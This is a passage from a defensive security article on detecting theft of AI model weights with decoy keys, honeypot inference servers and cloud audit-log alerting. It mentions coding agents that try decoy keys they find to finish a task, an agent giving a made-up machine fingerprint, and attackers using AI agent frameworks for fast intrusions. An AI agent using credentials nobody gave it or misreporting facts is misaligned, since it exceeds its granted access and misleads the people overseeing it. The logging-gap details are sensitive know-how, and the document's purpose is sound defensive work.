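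The other method is to invent a key and plant it next to the address of a server that the defender controls. Many companies send their prompts through an internal gateway, so a configuration file with a gateway address and a key looks normal. A program that uses the file unchanged will send its first request to the defender's server. Tracebit advises having the server record the request, raise the alarm and return nothing that resembles real data. This method fails if a thief takes only the key and tries it at the real provider, because the provider will reject the key without alerting the defender.

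Ready-made tools for planting decoy model keys are recent. According to *Honeypots for AI Agents*, a tool called Snare plants 18 types of credential, including OpenAI and Anthropic keys, which Thinkst's Canarytokens doesn't offer. Snare's AWS decoy runs a local command when a program looks up the key, so it can raise an alarm without waiting for Amazon's log. Someone who only reads the file containing the decoy wouldn't trigger it.

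An ordinary AWS key also attracts people who want free access to models, such as the thief who tried 53 planted keys on Amazon Bedrock.

### Where the keys belong

Decoy keys work best in places where real keys are also found but no program will use the decoys by accident. Programs that use AWS look for keys in a few standard places. If a defender plants a decoy in a training job under the standard name `AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID`, the job may use it in place of the real one, fail to read its data and raise a false alarm. Zeltser's *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* suggests safer places, such as a separate file called `credentials.legacy` or a profile named "backup" inside the real credentials file. A program will not use that profile unless someone selects it.

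| Place | Suitable decoy | What its use suggests | Innocent cause to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook server | A "backup" profile in the credentials file | Somebody read a researcher's files | The researcher or a coding agent tried it |
| Training configuration | A key under a non-standard name | Somebody read the job's settings or its repository | An engineer reused the settings for another job |
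| Build system | An unused secret among the real ones | A workflow leaked its secrets | The company's own scanner tested it |
| Storage bucket | A README with a key for "diagnostics" | Somebody opened files in the bucket | A new employee followed the README |
| AI agent's settings | An entry for a fake tool server | Somebody read the settings and connected | The agent connected by itself |

Build systems deserve particular attention in machine learning because they often assemble the software for training jobs and inference servers, which requires powerful keys. However, security teams commonly scan their own repositories for keys with programs such as TruffleHog, and a scan that tests each key will trigger the decoys. Grafana Labs also advises using few decoys in public repositories, where outsiders' automated scanners try any key they find.

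The fake tool server in the last row uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools. Thinkst's *One for all the models out there!* (2026) introduced a decoy settings file that lists such a server. The defender can choose an alert when something connects, or only when it tries to use a tool. Zeltser recommends marking the server as disabled in the settings of the company's own agents, which may otherwise connect automatically.

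Coding agents make false alarms more likely, because they read many files and may try a decoy key they find in order to finish a task. Tracebit says that Synthesia, which makes AI video software, uses decoy keys to check that its own agents don't do this. Even though no intruder is involved, a company would still want to know that its agent uses keys nobody gave it.

Staff need some warning about decoys. A few Grafana Labs employees set them off while looking around before the company had announced them. Telling everyone reduces such alerts but may tip off a dishonest insider. One compromise is to tell staff that decoys exist and that they should never try a key they weren't given, but to let only the security team know where the decoys are.

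### A model server without a model

Some intruders look for inference servers as well as keys, and a flaw in the server software can give them control of the machine. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) presents a low-interaction honeypot that imitates these servers without running a model.

InferD answers visitors with replies prepared in advance. It can imitate Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine. When a visitor asks which models are available, InferD returns one of 15 to 20 prepared lists. If the visitor sends a prompt, InferD picks one of 40 to 60 prepared answers and changes a few details, such as the request number, the count of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) and some of the words. If the visitor asks it to download another model, InferD sends a plausible reply but downloads nothing. It records what the visitor asked the server to do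 in each case.

InferD imitates parts of real programs that have known flaws, so that intruders will send it the code they use to exploit them. For example, LiteLLM, a gateway that passes prompts to model providers, has a function that tests the connection to a tool by starting whatever program the request specifies. InferD accepts such a request, stores the code and returns a prepared reply.

A firewall rule in the operating system adds a second layer of protection. All of InferD's imitations run under one user account with few rights, and the system drops every new connection that this account tries to open to another machine. Replies still reach visitors because they travel over connections that the visitors opened. The rule is necessary because InferD's container software would otherwise let it connect anywhere. If a programming error made an imitation follow a web address from an attacker,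 the system would block the request.

An intruder who found a way to run code inside InferD, and then a second flaw that gave administrator rights, could remove this rule, so Hammouchi and Lenzini slightly overstate its strength when they say that no bug in an imitation can defeat it. Even without the second flaw, the intruder could send data back over the connection they had opened. But InferD never executes what visitors send, so an attacker would have little to exploit, and they would gain little by breaking in because it holds no real keys or data.

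Running a decoy server in a container can also hide where requests come from. With the usual network settings, the container software replaces every visitor's address with its own internal one and reports no error, so the log looks complete. Inside a company, this would hide which machine was compromised. InferD avoids this by using the host machine's network directly.

### Open servers and imitation cloud services

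InferD imitates fourteen services, divided into two "surfaces". The first consists of nine programs that organisations run themselves, including Ollama, the notebook software Jupyter and the experiment tracker MLflow. Each imitation listens on the program's usual port, a numbered channel for network connections, so intruders can find it by scanning. Many real servers are exposed in the same way. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine, but operators who follow its instructions for serving several users open it to the network.

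The second surface imitates five cloud interfaces, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini. A visitor is expected to present a key, and InferD checks whether the defender planted that key and, if so, which one it is. Cobalt's *Building Honey AI Part 1* explains that this needs a honeypot built for AI services, because a general web honeypot records only a request to an unfamiliar page. A specialised honeypot can show which provider's keys a visitor is testing and whether the visitor is trying to extract a model's hidden instructions.

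A thief with an OpenAI key would normally try it at OpenAI, not on an unknown server, so a decoy AI server needs planted keys that come with its address. During InferD's eight-week trial, nobody used a planted key on the server. Hammouchi and Lenzini attribute this partly to not having planted any keys where thieves collect them.

### Why InferD has no real model

Other honeypots use a language model to write their replies. Bridges and colleagues see promise in this for imitating a command line, where visitors may type almost anything. Hammouchi and Lenzini considered using a model for InferD but decided against it. A model costs money to run and gives different answers to the same request, which makes the records harder to analyse. Intruders are also often looking for a working model, and this would give them one to manipulate.

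They also argue that a model's varying response times could give the honeypot away. This is their weakest argument, because response times vary on real inference servers too. InferD's own timing problem is that it answers in milliseconds, where a real model may need seconds. Its developers acknowledge this and plan to add an artificial delay, which would help.

The lack of a model has other drawbacks. InferD can't reason, so a visitor who asks for the product of two large numbers will probably get an unrelated answer. Hammouchi and Lenzini point out that only a fairly careful intruder would run this test, so the test is informative. But the intruders who leave after running it are the ones a defender would most like to observe. An intruder can also check whether an action had any effect, for example by telling the server to contact a machine they control and finding that no connection arrives.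 InferD's developers accept this weakness so that the server never executes anything.

If InferD picks at random from a pool of 50 answers, the chance of at least one repeat passes one half at the ninth request. This is sooner than they say, which is after a visitor has sent more requests than there are answers in the pool. The small changes keep the two replies from being identical, but a person or a language model comparing them would notice the resemblance.

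InferD's network behaviour may also differ from the real provider's, for instance in its security certificate or the order of its web headers. Bridges and colleagues include having too many unrelated services on one host among the common signs of a honeypot, and a machine that appears to run Ollama, Jupyter, MLflow and the services of three rival AI companies fits that description. A company using InferD as an alarm should turn on only the one or two services that its real servers run.

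Most of these weaknesses matter less for early warning than for research. A visitor has to connect to a decoy server before they can ask it an arithmetic question or compare its replies, and inside a private network that first connection is enough to trigger an alert.

*Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) describes Agent Provocateur, a decoy server built by Thinkst. It poses as an AI service and offers to help any AI agent that finds it, but it has no model behind it. It asks the visiting agent questions, such as which systems it plans to approach next and which user name it is running under, and sends an alert when the agent replies. The answers need checking, since one agent gave Thinkst a made-up fingerprint for its machine. To attract agents, the defender can leave pointers to the service, called breadcrumbs, such as a text file on a shared drive or an internal wiki.

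Thinkst also got agents to download and run code that gave Thinkst control of their machines. Taking control of a machine raises the same legal problem as a model file that reports home, and it isn't necessary for an alarm.

### What a real server adds, and what it risks

A high-interaction decoy would run the real inference software, perhaps with a small public model, so it would answer sums correctly and take a believable amount of time. Its main advantage is that the defender can watch what an intruder does after a successful attack. InferD's imitation of LiteLLM received programs that would have searched the machine for keys, but InferD never ran them, so Hammouchi and Lenzini had to decode them to find out what they would do. A vulnerable copy of LiteLLM would have run the programs, and the defender could have seen which files they opened, let them take decoy keys and watched where the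 intruder used the keys.

Such a server could become a base for attacks. Besides searching files, the same programs request the machine's identity from the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address where a rented machine can obtain temporary keys for its own use. If the decoy machine had a role in the company's real account, the intruder would get a working key. An intruder who controls the machine could also scan nearby servers, attack other organisations from the company's address or use its graphics processors for free.

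A defender who wants to use a real server as a decoy should therefore put it in a separate cloud account with a spending limit, give it no role and allow no route from it to real systems. The recordings should go to another machine, where the intruder can't delete them. A gateway has to restrict outgoing traffic, as in Spitzner's designs, but strict limits reduce what the defender learns. Many attack programs begin by downloading a second program, and the attack may stop there if the gateway blocks the download.

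Official guidance treats this kind of honeypot as a step for experienced teams. *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using cyber decoys* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency recommends starting with simple alarms such as fake credentials. Drawing intruders into a controlled environment comes later because it requires isolated systems, thorough logging and staff who can handle the operational and legal risks. The US government's standard security control on decoys, which appears in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *SC-26*, also calls for isolation and says that some uses may need legal advice beforehand.

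A real AI server is hard to justify as a decoy if the only goal is early warning. It raises the first alert no sooner than an imitation does, and someone has to monitor it for as long as it runs.

### Inside the network or on the open internet

A decoy server gives very different information depending on who can reach it. On the open internet, automated scanners find it within hours. InferD averaged about 430 requests a day, many from known scanning services. A company that raised an alert for each request would learn only that internet scanning is common. hrbrmstr, who runs honeypots on public addresses, writes in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (2026) that this background noise is "increasingly of little value", and has instead started planting decoy keys in those honeypots.

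Outsiders can't reach a decoy inside a private network without first getting past the company's defences. A connection to it means an intruder is already inside, an employee is exploring, or one of the company's own tools is scanning the network. The security team can list its scanners in advance and exclude them. An internal honeypot can show that the company has been breached, while an external one can show which attacks are common and which software flaws intruders currently exploit. OODA Loop's *Deception needs to be an essential element of your cyber defense strategy* understates this difference when it says that internal honeypots have the same advantages as external ones "with less noise".

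InferD was built to study the internet, and its paper says that it reveals nothing about activity confined to a victim's own network. The software could still run on a private address, with a name like those of the real servers nearby. It would also need a few clues to its location, such as its address in an old notebook, because an intruder inside a large cloud network may never scan the part where it sits.

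Planted model keys are an exception to the rule that alarms belong inside the network. A thief may try a stolen key from anywhere, so the imitation cloud service that receives it must be reachable from the internet. Scanners will find the service too, but the defender can ignore any visitor that doesn't present a planted key. Nobody could guess a long random key, so if each key was stored in only one private place, its arrival shows that someone copied data from there.

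## How a touched decoy becomes a high-severity alert

The alert for a touched decoy comes from a rule that monitors the cloud provider's audit log, not from the decoy itself. Both the log and the rule depend on settings that are easy to get wrong.

### One read, from request to pager

Suppose an intruder has stolen a temporary key from a training machine. From a rented server, the intruder starts copying the decoy folder `checkpoints/atlas-70b/release-candidate-3/` with AWS's command-line tool. The tool sends S3 a `GetObject` request to download a file or part of one. S3 checks the key and its permissions, sends the data, and reports the request to CloudTrail, AWS's audit log service.

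CloudTrail then writes an entry like the one below. The values are invented, but the fields are those in AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*.

| Field | Value | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| `eventTime` | 1 December, 02:14:09 UTC | When the request finished |
| `eventName` | `GetObject` | The action |
| `userIdentity` | Role `training-node`, session `i-0c1d2e3f4a5b6c7d8` | The role, and here also the machine that was given the key |
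| `sourceIPAddress` | 203.0.113.40 | Where the request came from |
| `userAgent` | `aws-cli/2` | The sending program, as described by the sender |
| `requestParameters` | The bucket, and a path ending in `model-00007-of-00030.safetensors` | The file |
| `errorCode` | Absent | The request succeeded; a refusal would show `AccessDenied` |
| `additionalEventData` | 8,388,608 bytes sent | The size of this read |
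| `eventID` | A unique identifier | Lets a program recognise duplicates |

The read is only 8 MB because the tool normally fetches large files in pieces. Copying one 4.7 GB shard leaves about 560 entries, and copying the whole 141 GB decoy leaves about 16,800. The alerting program has to group these entries, or the person on call will get thousands of messages about one theft.

CloudTrail passes the entry to EventBridge, AWS's event router, which compares it with rules that the defender has written. A matching rule starts a small program that could work like this:

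```
for each log entry that names a decoy:
    if an entry with this ID has already arrived: stop
    if identity, action, address and hour all match an exclusion:
        keep the entry and stop

    add context: where the decoy is, who owns the identity,
                 what else the identity did in the past day

    severity = HIGH
    if the request only listed file names:            severity = MEDIUM
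    if this identity has read over 1 GB from decoys:  severity = CRITICAL
    if a decoy key signed the request:                severity = CRITICAL

    if an alert for this identity is already open:
        add the entry, and page again only if the severity has risen
    otherwise:
        open an alert, and page someone if it is HIGH or CRITICAL
```

Without this context, someone who has just woken up would struggle to interpret the raw log entry. In this case the program finds that the file is a decoy, that `training-node` belongs to the team that trains the models, and that the sender's address belongs to neither the company nor AWS. A training machine has no reason to send requests from an outside address, so somebody has probably stolen its key. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2*, the log can also show whether a human user signed in with a second factor and which roles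 they assumed.

The page can then be short: "HIGH: decoy weights read at 02:14 UTC with the key of training machine i-0c1d2e3f4a5b6c7d8, from an unknown outside address. 8 MB read so far. The key's role can also read the real weights."

The last step is to alert a person. AWS's decoy template sends alerts only as far as Security Hub, a console that collects security findings, so the customer has to connect it to a pager. Tracebit's *How do I detect an attacker in my AWS environment* says email is the quickest method to set up, but most teams move on to a chat channel or a paging service because there may be nobody watching the inbox.

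The alert should include the whole log entry. Seng's *Building a Cloud-Native S3 Honeypot Detection Pipeline on AWS* describes a pipeline that sends an email after a single read of a decoy file, then searches CloudTrail's event history for the reader's address. But according to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*, the event history doesn't include data events, so the search should find nothing. Seng's filter also matches only `aws-keys.txt` and ignores the bucket's three other decoys.

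### Which requests leave an entry

EventBridge receives log entries only if the account has a trail, a CloudTrail setting that selects and saves events. To catch reads of a decoy file, the trail must also include data events for the decoy's bucket. Without them, the setup looks normal, but no alert arrives when an intruder reads the file. Tracebit calls confusion between management events and data events the most common reason that home-made decoys on AWS fail.

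The table shows how AWS treats the requests an intruder is likely to make. Its last column refers to an EventBridge rule with the default setting.

| Request | Type of event | Logged by default | Reaches a default rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the account's buckets | Read-only management | Yes | No |
| Read a bucket's settings | Read-only management | Yes | No |
| List the files in a bucket | Data | No | Yes, once logged |
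| Check a file's size (`HeadObject`) | Data | No | Yes, once logged |
| Read a file (`GetObject`) | Data | No | Yes, once logged |
| Read a stored secret (`GetSecretValue`) | Read-only management | Yes | No |
| Ask whom a key belongs to (`GetCallerIdentity`) | Read-only management | Yes | No |

Logging costs $0.10 per 100,000 data events, so recording a theft of the entire decoy would cost less than two cents. Many companies could also log reads of their real weights, since logging a million reads a day would cost $1 a day. Logging both would make the decoy less obvious, because an intruder who can read the trail's settings might otherwise wonder why the company logs only one bucket.

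AWS's storage guide suggests leaving out `HeadObject` log entries to save money. That makes sense for a busy bucket, but not for a decoy, where a size check may be the first sign of interest. AWS's decoy template covers `HeadObject` and `GetObject` but doesn't react when someone lists the files. Thinkst's infrastructure token does react to listing, and Thinkst suggests testing a decoy by listing it.

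CloudTrail records both anonymous and denied requests, according to AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3*. It doesn't record requests with invalid credentials, but this matters little because someone without a working key can't do much.

A more serious gap affects companies whose machines reach S3 through a VPC endpoint, a private connection with its own access policy. If that policy blocks a request, the bucket's owner receives no log entry. An intruder on a training machine behind such an endpoint could therefore try to read the decoy without raising the alarm. AWS can record these refusals as network activity events, but the customer has to turn on this logging and pay extra for it.

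### Secrets, keys and the router's old filter

AWS's decoy guide says that EventBridge drops read-only management events, whose names usually begin with "Get", "List" or "Describe", so a rule can't react to `GetSecretValue`. The guide's workaround is to have the rule react to `Decrypt` instead. Stored secrets are encrypted, so when someone reads one, AWS also sends a `Decrypt` request to its key-management service, and EventBridge doesn't drop that event.

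The workaround is no longer necessary. AWS's *Amazon EventBridge EventBus announces support for read-only API events from CloudTrail* (2023) introduced a setting that lets a rule receive read-only management events at no charge. According to AWS's current documentation, a rule in the default state, `ENABLED`, still receives only management events that change something, along with data events. To receive read-only management events, the rule needs the state `ENABLED_WITH_ALL_CLOUDTRAIL_MANAGEMENT_EVENTS`. AWS supports this state through its command-line tool and templates, but not through its web console.

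A new decoy secret should use this setting, and its alert rule should match `GetSecretValue` directly, because that also catches refused reads, which the `Decrypt` method misses. The rule should name that exact action because some read-only requests are very common.

The setting matters even more for decoy keys, because a rule in its default state never receives `GetCallerIdentity`, the request that exposed the intruder at Grafana Labs. A defender who builds a decoy key by hand and leaves the rule in that state could miss a thief who makes only that request.

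The documentation is less clear about decoy roles. AWS's decoy template uses an ordinary rule to catch attempts to assume a role, but a newer AWS page uses the same action to illustrate the wider setting. The safe choice is to use the wider setting and test it.

Two other configuration gaps can prevent an alert. Puthran and Park explain in *Introducing support for read-only management events in Amazon EventBridge* that if a rule forwards read-only events to another account, the receiving rule also needs the wider setting. A rule also works only in its own region, AWS's term for a geographical group of data centres. A decoy bucket stays in one region, but a thief can try a stolen key in any region, so the defender needs a trail that covers every region and a rule in each one.

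### Google Cloud and Azure

According to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*, reads of stored files go in the Data Access logs, which the defender has to turn on. Trend Micro's *enable data access audit logs* explains that the `DATA_READ` category covers listing and reading files, while `ADMIN_READ` covers listing buckets. A decoy bucket therefore needs `DATA_READ`. If an intruder copies a file straight into another bucket, the log entry also includes the destination, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*. The defender can then create an alert that searches the logs for the decoy's name.

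Microsoft's Azure similarly records changes to the account automatically in its activity log, but not reads of stored files. To record reads, the defender has to create a "diagnostic setting" for the storage account, select the `StorageRead` category and send the entries to a log workspace. An alert rule can then search the workspace on a schedule.

### How long the alert takes

An AWS log entry can reach the defender by several routes, with very different delays.

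| Route | Delay stated by AWS | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| EventBridge | 0.13 seconds within the router | Excludes the time CloudTrail takes to send the entry |
| CloudTrail files in a storage bucket | About 5 minutes on average | Not guaranteed |
| CloudWatch Logs, AWS's log-search service | About 5 minutes on average | Not guaranteed |
| S3 server access logs, a separate record of requests to a bucket | A few hours | Some entries may never arrive |

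The EventBridge figure comes from AWS's *Amazon EventBridge announces up to 94% improvement in end-to-end latency* (2024). It describes the fastest step between the read and the alert, so the alert is unlikely to arrive within a second of the read. AWS estimates that CloudTrail events typically arrive within five minutes. EventBridge is still the best route for a decoy because it forwards each log entry as it arrives instead of waiting for a file of entries.

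AWS's documentation is inconsistent about how quickly CloudTrail delivers management events. *Logging options for Amazon S3* gives 15 minutes for management events and 5 minutes for data events, while *Sending events to CloudWatch Logs* gives an average of about 5 minutes for all events. The 15-minute figure is probably out of date, since Cox (2023) notes in *How fast is CloudTrail today* that AWS changed the figure in its documentation from 15 minutes to 5 in March 2023.

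Cox also measured the delay for CloudTrail files, using a week of data from Tracebit's own AWS accounts. The average was about two and a half minutes, and 99% of events arrived within just over five minutes. Fewer than one in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes, but the slowest took over 16 hours. Accounts with other patterns of use might give different results.

The delay was longest in regions with little activity. In Tracebit's busiest region, the average for one service was 2 minutes 44 seconds, while in a very quiet region nearly every event took five minutes. Cox attributes this to a five-minute timer that starts with the first event, with CloudTrail writing the file when the timer runs out. Events that arrive later in the period are written sooner after they occur, but an isolated event starts the timer itself and so takes the full five minutes.

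This is a problem for decoy keys kept in an otherwise empty account, where almost every touch will be an isolated event. Cox suggests making a harmless request every 30 seconds so that a timer is always running, but hasn't tested the idea. Using EventBridge avoids the wait for a file.

At ten gigabits per second, copying the whole 141 GB decoy takes under two minutes, so a thief could finish within the five minutes it can take for the first CloudTrail file to arrive.

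Some CloudTrail entries may never arrive. AWS's *Amazon EventBridge events* states that AWS services deliver events to CloudTrail on a "best effort" basis. A scheduled search of the saved CloudTrail files would catch a touch that EventBridge missed, but not one that never reached CloudTrail. The separate server access logs could fill that gap, but they are too slow and unreliable for the main alarm. AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* also says they aren't meant to be a complete account of all requests.

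### Why one touch is enough

Most alerts about unusual behaviour need a baseline of normal activity. GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, builds one for each identity and reports departures from it. This is useful for real files, which staff read every day, but Tracebit points out that if suspicious activity from one address continues, GuardDuty can come to treat it as normal and stop reporting it. Many GuardDuty findings about intruders exploring an account also have low severity by default, so a security team may never look at them.

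A decoy needs no baseline because the expected number of reads is zero. The defender doesn't have to decide whether 50 reads an hour is suspicious or wait for a pattern to form. The first read justifies a high-severity alert if the defender has accounted for the known innocent causes. A later section estimates how often such an alert is real.

Decoys raise few alerts, which also affects how people respond to them. Tracebit, which sells decoys, describes a customer whose security team received a decoy alert, identified the compromised identity and replaced its credentials within 30 minutes. Another tool had flagged the same activity, but nobody had acted on it because that tool raised alerts constantly. One case from a vendor proves little, but it shows how a decoy can help even when another tool has already detected the activity.

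The hundredth touch of a decoy can mean something different from the first, so Tracebit goes too far in saying that the two "carry the same meaning". A program that has read a decoy at 3 a.m. for a hundred nights is probably a forgotten backup job, whereas an intruder who makes a hundred requests in a minute is probably copying the folder.

### Grading the alert

An alert's severity should reflect its urgency. The defender can base it on how the decoy was touched, then raise it if the context is worrying.

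| Touch | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the decoy bucket's files | Medium: look at it the same day | Inventory tools and curious staff also do this |
| Checking a file's size, reading part of it, or a refused read | High: page someone | Somebody chose this particular file |
| Reading more than 1 GB | Critical: page someone and keep calling | Somebody is copying weights, perhaps real ones too |
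| Using a decoy key from a private place | Critical | Somebody took a key and tried it |

A small read shouldn't get a low grade, because an intruder who fetches only the headers of the thirty shards (about 85 KB) knows how model files work and is checking whether these are genuine. The 1 GB limit is arbitrary, but far above what inspecting headers or opening the small text files requires. It affects only the grade, since the first read has already paged someone.

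A refused read of a decoy should have the same severity as a small successful one. The refusal protects only the decoy, which is worthless, and the same identity may have permission to read the real weights. The identity's access often matters more than what it did to the decoy. Listing files is normally a medium alert, but it should become high if the identity can read the real weights or the request comes from an unknown address.

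The program measures how much an identity has read by adding up the bytes in that identity's log entries. AWS's storage guide includes a query that does this for each user and bucket. Some types of request have no byte count, so the program should also count requests and distinct files. Requests for all thirty shards are a strong sign of copying, even without byte counts.

### What exclusions hide

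Some authorised programs will touch a decoy however carefully the defender places it. The best solution is to configure these programs to skip the decoy. If a program must read it, the defender can exclude that program from the alert, but every exclusion gives an intruder a way to avoid the alert.

| Exclusion | What it can hide | A safer version |
|---|---|---|
| All reads by the backup role | A thief who has stolen that role, which can probably read the real weights | Exclude it only from the backup server's address, during backup hours |
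| All reads by a security scanner | An intruder who has taken over the scanner | Exclude only the scanner's usual actions, from its usual address |
| All requests by AWS services | An intruder who gets an AWS service to read the files | Exclude one named service |
| All requests from the office network | A dishonest employee, or an intruder on a staff laptop | Avoid this exclusion |

Thieves target backup and scanning roles because they can often read every bucket. A defender who excludes these roles from all decoy alerts gets no warning when some of the most dangerous stolen keys are used. One remedy is to add a second decoy bucket that isn't on the backup job's list. The real job never accesses that bucket, so the defender can have it alert on the backup role and catch a thief who uses the role to explore.

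An exclusion should never depend on the `userAgent` field alone, since the sender can set it to any value. Exclusions also need an expiry date, or they will stay in place after the programs that required them are gone.

Excluding a program in the alert rule is safer than excluding it in the logging settings, because the log entry is still saved even though nobody is paged. AWS's *Logging data events* describes a ready-made filter that leaves out events started by AWS services. If the defender uses it on the decoy's trail, CloudTrail never saves those entries, so an investigator can't look at them later.

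### Keeping the log away from the intruder

An intruder with administrator rights can turn off the alarm. In the Sysdig case, the intruder had those rights within eight minutes. On AWS, an intruder can stop a trail, delete it or remove the decoy bucket from its data events with a single request, and can disable the EventBridge rule with another. Nobody should make these changes without warning the security team, so each should trigger its own immediate alert.

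The defender should also keep the logs in a separate account that few people can access. Prowler, a tool that checks cloud settings, recommends this along with encryption and integrity validation, which uses digital signatures to detect altered log files. The separate account protects entries already stored there, but it doesn't help if the intruder stops new ones from being written.

An organisation-wide trail addresses this problem because an administrator of an ordinary account can't turn it off. The company creates the trail from the central account that manages all its others, so an intruder would need to take over that account as well.

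The alert rule should also run in the security account, with the list of decoys stored there. The ordinary account then needs only a general rule that forwards storage events, so an intruder who reads that rule can't tell from it which bucket is fake. CloudWatch Logs is less suitable because an ordinary trail can send entries only to a log group in its own account, where the intruder may be an administrator.

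### Test touches

A decoy that sends no alerts may be untouched, or its alarm may be broken. Somebody may have changed the audit logging settings, disabled the alert rule or closed the chat channel that received the alerts. The only way to find out is to touch the decoy and check whether an alert arrives.

AWS's decoy guide gives a test command for each of its decoys. For a weight bucket, the defender should list the files, read part of one, and try to read one with an identity that lacks permission. The guide also suggests copying a decoy file directly into another bucket. This test is useful for large files because S3 makes the copy internally under a different action name, and the size check that the command-line tool makes first may be the only step that triggers the rule. An intruder who skips that check might not trigger the alert.

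Each type of decoy needs its own test, since a working alarm on a bucket doesn't show that the rule for stored secrets works. For a decoy key, the test should include calling `GetCallerIdentity` in a region the company doesn't use. If an alert doesn't arrive, EventBridge's logs can help locate the fault. In an example from AWS, the logs show that an event reached its target and how many milliseconds it took.

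A weekly automatic test limits how long a broken alarm can go unnoticed. The test program should compare the `eventTime` in the log with the time the alert arrived to measure the company's own alert delay. It can close test alerts that arrive as planned and page someone only when one is missing. About once a month, a test should page someone anyway, to check that the page still reaches the right person.

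Closing test alerts automatically is itself an exclusion, and an intruder who steals the test identity could read the decoy unnoticed. The identity should therefore have access only to the decoys, and the program should close an alert only if it matches a test the program has just run.

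## Stopping the theft once the alert has sounded

An alert prevents a theft only if a person or a program blocks the intruder before the copying finishes. The defender can use the size of the weights, the speed of the connection and the length of each response step to estimate in advance whether there will be enough time.

### How long a copy takes

Copying S bytes at R bits per second takes 8S/R seconds, since a byte is eight bits. At 1 gigabit per second, copying the 141 GB model that the decoy folder imitates takes about 19 minutes.

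Suppose, for illustration, that the log entry takes five minutes to arrive, the person on call needs 15 more to wake up and understand the alert, and blocking the thief takes another two. The response then takes 22 minutes. An automated response might take six, five of them spent waiting for the log entry. The table shows how much of the model the thief gets if the copying starts as soon as the decoy is touched.

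| Outbound speed | Time to copy 141 GB | Copied in 22 minutes | Copied in 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 1.9 minutes | All | All |
| 1 gigabit per second | 19 minutes | All | 32% |
| 100 megabits per second | 3.1 hours | 12% | 3% |
| 10 megabits per second | 31 hours | 1% | 0.3% |

At 1 gigabit per second, the person on call is three minutes too late. At 10, the program is too late as well.

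If an intruder tries a decoy key half an hour before reaching the real weights, the defender has enough time to stop the theft, whatever the connection speed. A dummy weight file leaves no time to act if the intruder opens it after copying the real ones. Decoy keys on laptops and build servers can therefore do more to prevent a theft than a dummy file beside the real weights.

Larger models take longer to steal. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes each, take 27 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second and 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second. But a thief who controls a machine inside the company could first round each weight from sixteen bits to four, which cuts the data to about a quarter with some loss of quality. An incomplete copy may also have some value, since a thief with enough computing power could try to retrain the missing layers.

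### Limiting outbound traffic

The defender can't do much about the size of the model but can limit how fast data leaves. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures the company introduced with Claude Opus 4, including limits on traffic out of the environments that hold model weights. Anthropic explains that such limits turn the size of the weights into an advantage for the defender. It called its limits "preliminary" and expected to lower them until it would be very difficult for a thief to remove the weights before being detected.

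By the formula, the company has to hold outbound traffic to about 85 megabits per second to keep a thief from copying more than a tenth of the 141 GB model in 22 minutes. A service that only sends text could operate within that limit, because a thousand users who each receive 50 tokens a second need roughly 2 megabits per second, before network protocol overhead. Moving weights to another data centre is harder under the limit, so such transfers need a separate, approved route.

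The limit has to apply to all machines together, or a thief can spread the copying over a hundred of them. It also has to cover every way out, which is difficult in the cloud. In the earlier example, the thief uses a stolen key on a rented server, so the files travel from S3 to that server without crossing the company's network. A limit on the training cluster's traffic would have no effect. The company has to set the weight bucket to refuse requests from outside its private network, and block copies to other AWS customers' buckets.

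Even a strict limit on transfer speed fails if nobody notices the theft. At 10 megabits per second, a thief could copy the whole model in 31 hours, less than the weekend that the intruder at Hugging Face had. A limit works well with a decoy because the decoy alerts defenders to the intrusion and the limit gives them time to respond.

Anthropic also requires employees who need access to the weights to sign in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation. The permission expires automatically. This makes a single stolen account less useful, and it makes the real weights work a little like a decoy, since any read by an employee without a matching approval is suspicious. The weak point is software that needs standing access. An inference server has to load the weights whenever it restarts, so an intruder who takes over its identity can read them without anyone's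 approval.

### How fast intruders now move

Attackers have begun to use agentic offensive frameworks, which are programs that direct one or more AI agents through an intrusion. The best known is ARTEX, which its developer released in July 2026 as an open-source tool for authorised security testing. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes attackers using such frameworks for highly automated intrusions. According to Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*, Google found that one attacker took about four hours to go from taking over an account to gaining deep access to the victim's systems, and only 15 minutes in one case.

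The FBI advisory *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026) reports that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. ARTEX's heavy, conspicuous traffic may set off alerts, but the FBI warns that the tool's speed leaves defenders little time to coordinate a response. The developer withdrew the original code in October, but copies continue to circulate.

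Other cases from 2026 vary widely in speed.

| Case | Reported time |
|---|---|
| Attackers compromise a cloud resource, then plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials | Under 6 hours |
| An attacker breaches an enterprise network with the help of AI agents | Under 10 hours |
| A lone attacker compromises a cloud target, work that would once have taken weeks | 72 hours |

The six-hour case comes from Google's researchers, as reported in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports the network breach, which Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 team investigated. *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the 72-hour attack, based on an account by Sygnia, a security company. Investigators chose to publish these cases, so they show what is possible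 but are weak evidence of what a typical intrusion looks like.

Many intruders are still slow. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual report from Google's incident responders, gives a median of 14 days between a break-in and its discovery, up from 11, largely because of long-running espionage and North Korean IT workers who get themselves hired. It also finds that one attacker can hand access to another in under 30 seconds, so a serious compromise can soon follow an alert that looks minor.

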